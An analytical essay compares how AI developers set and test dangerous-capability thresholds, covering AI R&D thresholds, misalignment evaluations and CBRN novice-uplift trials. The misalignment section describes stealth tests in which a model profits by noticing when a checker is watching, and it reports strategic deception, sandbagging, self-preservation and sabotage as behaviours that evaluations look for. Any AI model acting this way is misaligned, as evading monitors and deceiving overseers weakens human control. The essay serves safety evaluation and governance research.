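The less demanding thresholds measure different things. Anthropic's depends on whether a model can replace a person, OpenAI's on whether it can assist one, and Google DeepMind's on how much it speeds up the whole field. A model that programmed very well but could not choose its next experiment might reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's AI R&D-4. If computing power rather than staff limited progress, the same model might not come close to doubling the field's pace.

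The companies also differed in how easy they made it to rule the thresholds out. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Google DeepMind used five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Deep Think scored an average of 0.96 relative to human-written solutions, below the alert threshold and below human performance overall. Google DeepMind concluded "no" for Autonomy 1 and "likely no" for Uplift 1. Because the tasks are narrower than real research, a low score is better evidence that a model is below a threshold than a high score is that it has reached one.

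In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

### Misalignment

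Misalignment is hard to fit into a capability threshold because it concerns what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Google DeepMind tested for two abilities a model would need to undermine human control: *situational awareness* (working out and using details of its own circumstances) and *stealth* (getting around oversight). A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough of both that, without further mitigations, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, the company could not rule this out even by monitoring the model's written reasoning.

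In one of the stealth challenges, the model works in customer support and has to close as many requests as possible. Breaking the rules saves time, but an automated checker penalises violations it catches, so the model does best if it works out when the checker is monitoring it. In one of the awareness challenges, the model has to notice that its own settings limit the length of its answers and then change them. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google DeepMind judged both below Level 1.

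Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it will fail if a later model has the same tendency and more skill. The thresholds also commit the company to little, because version 3.0 of the framework calls them illustrative and sets no rule for when the risk is acceptable.

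OpenAI's first framework covered part of this area under a tracked category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI turned two parts of that category into research categories: the ability to work for long periods without human direction, and the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown. It said the threat models were not yet mature enough. Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards were also research categories.

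These categories could still affect a release. OpenAI's framework lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response when a model is High in any tracked category, including biology. Anthropic's policy required a written case about misalignment at AI R&D-4, but not at CBRN-3.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals, self-preservation, sandbagging and the ability to carry out subtle sabotage, in what it described as its first detailed alignment assessment. It published the assessment separately from the tests that its Responsible Scaling Policy required. The policy named no result on these alignment tests that would have triggered stronger safeguards, and it named none for cyberattacks either.

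### Gaps that have closed or opened since

Anthropic has since added a threshold for misalignment. Its current policy applies this to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its capabilities, so the same model could meet it inside an AI company but not elsewhere.

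The current policy also replaces both AI research thresholds with one. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, effective training compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). That is far less than the roughly thousandfold growth in the old AI R&D-5 threshold. The doubling matches Google DeepMind's example in version 2.0 of its framework. But Anthropic's policy no longer has a threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

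Anthropic opened another gap when it limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Its policy has no threshold for persuasion either.

OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It names harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risk categories. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

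The new categories do not yet have comparable thresholds. Loss of control has three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, and manipulation has none. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. Nuclear and radiological weapons now fall under the CBRN category, but its two upper tiers still mention only biological and chemical threats.

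## Trials that tested several developers' models on the same people

In 2025, each company judged its own models with its own tests. Two studies published in February 2026 gave the same novices models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the novices' results with those of people who had only the internet. One study took place in a laboratory and the other at a computer, and their results seem at first to conflict.

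### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models.

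Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks used no dangerous pathogens, but together they required skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which supplies to use.

The second group could use Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. The list does not include ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the trial covered only some of the models behind the 2025 verdicts.

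Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The P value below is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Measure | Internet alone | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.76 |
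| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The models seemed to help people get further into the tasks but did not help more people finish. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have had no effect or more than doubled the success rate.

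The result on the main measure is weak evidence that models don't help. Before the trial, the researchers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish the core tasks, but only nine people did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports a positive trend that was not statistically significant in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

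Google DeepMind cited this trial in November 2025, when it placed Gemini 3 Pro below its alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind named the organisation as Panoplia Laboratories, which METR (2026) confirms was Active Site's former name. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the trial, so it is probably also the larger laboratory study that Anthropic was co-sponsoring.

However, the trial cannot show how helpful Gemini was, because participants could choose any of the models and use several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the text generated, Gemini for 33% and Claude for 26%. The overall result could have been the same if one company's models had helped a great deal and another's had mostly confused people. Google DeepMind could reasonably take the trial as a sign that models of that generation added little to practical work, but not as a measurement of Gemini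 alone.

### A computer-based study with 57 novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 biology novices eight sets of difficult tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices, who had no scientific or technical background, answered the question sets, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without them.

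The baseline was again the internet without AI. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial, and only 11% of participants used it.

Access to models multiplied accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

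On SecureBio's virology questions, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts without AI. On questions about human pathogens, the same groups scored 41%, 10% and 31%. In molecular biology, experts still outscored novices with models, 33% to 25%. Models working alone scored 49% on the same questions, so the novices would have scored higher by submitting a model's answers unchanged.

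The models gave no advantage on one set of long virology tasks, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they think made the tasks a test of reading rather than searching. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that uplift can depend heavily on the baseline, since one well-chosen document may have removed it.

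This study can't isolate the effect of each developer's models either, because participants moved freely between them. Zhang and colleagues also tested four models from the three companies on the long virology tasks without human help. Those scores can rank the models, but they don't show which one helps a novice most, particularly when novices using the models do worse than the models alone.

### Why both results can be right

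The computer-based study tested whether novices could give the right answers, while the laboratory trial tested whether they could also carry them out by hand. For work done by hand, a written explanation may be a poor substitute for watching someone do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

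The size of an effect also depends on how many people succeed without AI. In the laboratory study, 55% of the internet group completed the cell culture task, so even a perfect model could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. In the computer-based study, accuracy started at 5%, so it could have risen by a factor of 20. The gap between the studies narrows when both results are expressed as odds ratios. The models multiplied the odds of completing the cell culture task by about 1.8 and the odds of a correct answer in the computer-based study by 4.16.

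Finally, participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful, so more practice might not have helped. But METR warns that trials like this one may underestimate what models can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn and others build tools that use the models.

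*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to study this risk empirically and argues for reading them together. I think the main lesson for the 2025 verdicts is that the choice of test could decide the result. A company that counted correct answers as significant help could have concluded that these models crossed its threshold, while one that required novices to finish the laboratory work would have had no evidence of that.

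### Amazon's rule for deciding that a model helps

Amazon's uplift study tested a single unreleased model, so it can't compare developers. But Gupta and colleagues published the rule they used to turn results into a verdict, so readers can see how a different rule would affect the verdict.

They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants or teams across the four kinds of CBRN weapon, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Every participant wrote a plan for an imaginary attack, under one of three conditions:

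- The first group wrote a plan using only a search engine, then returned for a second session to revise it with the model.
- The second group wrote a plan using only a search engine and did not return.
- The third group used the model from the start.

Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Some judged the science. Others, with backgrounds in areas such as law enforcement or terrorism studies, judged whether the attacker could carry out the plan undetected.

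Amazon's rule requires that at least one grade show a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for creating a plan and for revising one. The significance test corrects for the number of comparisons, so a chance result on one grade is less likely to decide the outcome.

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. They found the least uplift for biology, the main concern in all three companies' 2025 verdicts. Anthropic had reported a 2.53-fold uplift for biological planning with Claude Opus 4, but its participants had up to two days, while Amazon's had six hours for a first plan. The graders and scoring scales also differed, so the two results do not show that Claude Opus 4 was the more helpful model.

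Gupta and colleagues mark radiological weapons as meeting the rule for material uplift, but in their written results they report a significant gain only for creating plans. If the gain for revising plans was not significant, strictly applying the rule would mean that none of the four kinds of weapon showed material uplift.

In the revising test, nobody revised a plan without the model, so plans may have improved in the second session simply because people had four more hours. A second group revising their plans with only a search engine would have shown how much of the gain came from the model.

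The verdict also depends on what the rule measures. The table lists several other results reported by Gupta and colleagues alongside the material uplift verdict. The last row applies a rule invented for comparison.

| Rule | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift, as reported | No | No | Yes | No |
| Experts rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases | Yes (69%) | Yes (19%) | Yes (68%) | Yes (26%) |
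| Estimated chance of delivery at least matches the historical record | No (11% against 55%) | No (7% against 26%) | Yes (23% against 7%) | No (8% against 17%) |
| Estimated chance of delivery is at least 10% (invented rule) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A company that looked only at the quality of instruction would find the model over the line for all four kinds of weapon. The historical comparison matches the material uplift verdict, but partly because the line for radiological weapons is so low. That line is based on 42 past plots, three of which ended in the use of a weapon. If Amazon had applied the 55% line for chemical weapons to radiological ones, the model would have fallen well short.

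Amazon's overall standard is stricter than any single row because it requires the model to pass every capability test. The model did so only in the radiological area. Amazon then added safeguards for that area, retested the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The cell culture task in the laboratory trial is a borderline case for such a rule. The gain of 13.5 percentage points is large enough for Amazon's rule, but the P value of 0.059 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among regular attenders, the gain was 17.2 points and the P value was 0.025, which passes. That result no longer passes after a correction for the four individual tasks that Hong and colleagues compared, since 4 × 0.025 = 0.1. Whether the models "materially" helped therefore depends on which participants are counted and how strictly the researchers guard against chance results.

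### What the companies' reports leave out

Outsiders could apply one company's rule to another company's results if system cards gave enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for that detail, with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a report should explain, for example, which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how the company got the best performance from the model, and how human experts did on the same test.

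*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Even so, none of the three gave an example question or a full account of how the company had prompted and equipped the model.

The reports also left out different details about the same test. All three included a version of SecureBio's virology questions, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The original report showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

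A test's format can also hide differences between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version of the virology questions. When SecureBio used the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format could also hide a difference between models from two companies.

No company said which results would have changed its conclusion, and this is the most serious omission for comparing their verdicts. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they combined. The STREAM standard includes an example of what companies could publish, an invented report in which the developer lists five possible results before testing and commits to a higher risk level if at least three occur. One of the five is an uplift of 30 percentage points for novices. If each company published a statement like this, outsiders could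 work out what OpenAI would have concluded from Anthropic's evidence.

The first version of the STREAM standard covers only benchmarks, so a company could meet every criterion and still say little about its trials with people. In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally recommend that researchers running uplift studies describe whom they recruited and the smallest effect the study could detect. They also warn that control groups are becoming harder to keep free of AI, because search engines now include it and much online text is AI-generated.

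### What a test of equivalence would need

A trial can find no significant difference between two models without showing that they are equally helpful. Suppose a guild of piano tuners gives one chatbot to 100 beginners and a rival chatbot to another 100, and 45 succeed in each group. With groups this small, the true difference could easily be 11 or 12 percentage points in either direction. If the guild treats chatbots as equal only when they are within 10 points of each other, it cannot call these two equal. With 400 beginners in each group and the same success rate, the uncertainty shrinks to about 6 points, and the guild can call them equal.

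An equivalence test begins with a margin, the largest difference the researchers are willing to ignore. They conclude that two models are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The margin has to be small compared with the uplift. If one model raises scores by 15 points over internet access alone and another raises them by 5, a test with a margin of more than 10 points could find them equivalent, even though the first model gives three times as much uplift.

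The number of participants needed depends heavily on the measure. The figures below assume that the two models are equally helpful and that the researchers want an 80% chance of showing it.

| Measure | Margin | People needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a project that 6% of people complete | 2 points | About 2,400 |
| Finishing a project that 6% of people complete | 5 points | About 390 |
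| Finishing a task that 69% of people complete | 10 points | About 370 |
| An average score, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points | 10 points | About 70 |

The first two rows resemble the main measure of the laboratory trial, and the third resembles its cell culture task. A trial with a control group and one model from each of the three companies would need four groups of 370, or almost 1,500 people, nearly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Scoring people's progress on a scale, instead of recording only success or failure, could bring the total below 300.

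The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. METR points out that most of this was fixed cost and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. That is true if everyone can use every model, but to compare the developers' models separately, each participant should use only one, so every added model requires another group of people.

Those groups have to be alike, so the researchers would recruit one kind of novice, assign people to models at random, and give everyone the same training, time and tools. They would also need one baseline for all the models, most practically the present-day internet without AI. As far as possible, neither participants nor graders should know which developer's model a participant used. Amazon gave its model a false name for this reason.

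The tasks must also be ones where a better model would noticeably improve results. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their main measure even between participants who had models and those who had none. On a task that hard, a strong model and a weak one would probably produce similar results. Researchers could guard against this by including an older model they expect to be less helpful. If the trial detects no difference between the older model and the new ones, it cannot show that the new ones are equivalent to each other.

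Large trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. The results would come too late for the first verdict on a model, but they could show whether models given the same verdict had been equally helpful.

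Comparing the thresholds would also require each company to decide, before the trial, what result would put a model at its threshold. In the computer-based study, models raised novices' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, which is more than the 10 points in Amazon's rule but far less than the 30 points in the STREAM example. Two companies using those cutoffs would have reached opposite conclusions about the same models from the same people's answers.
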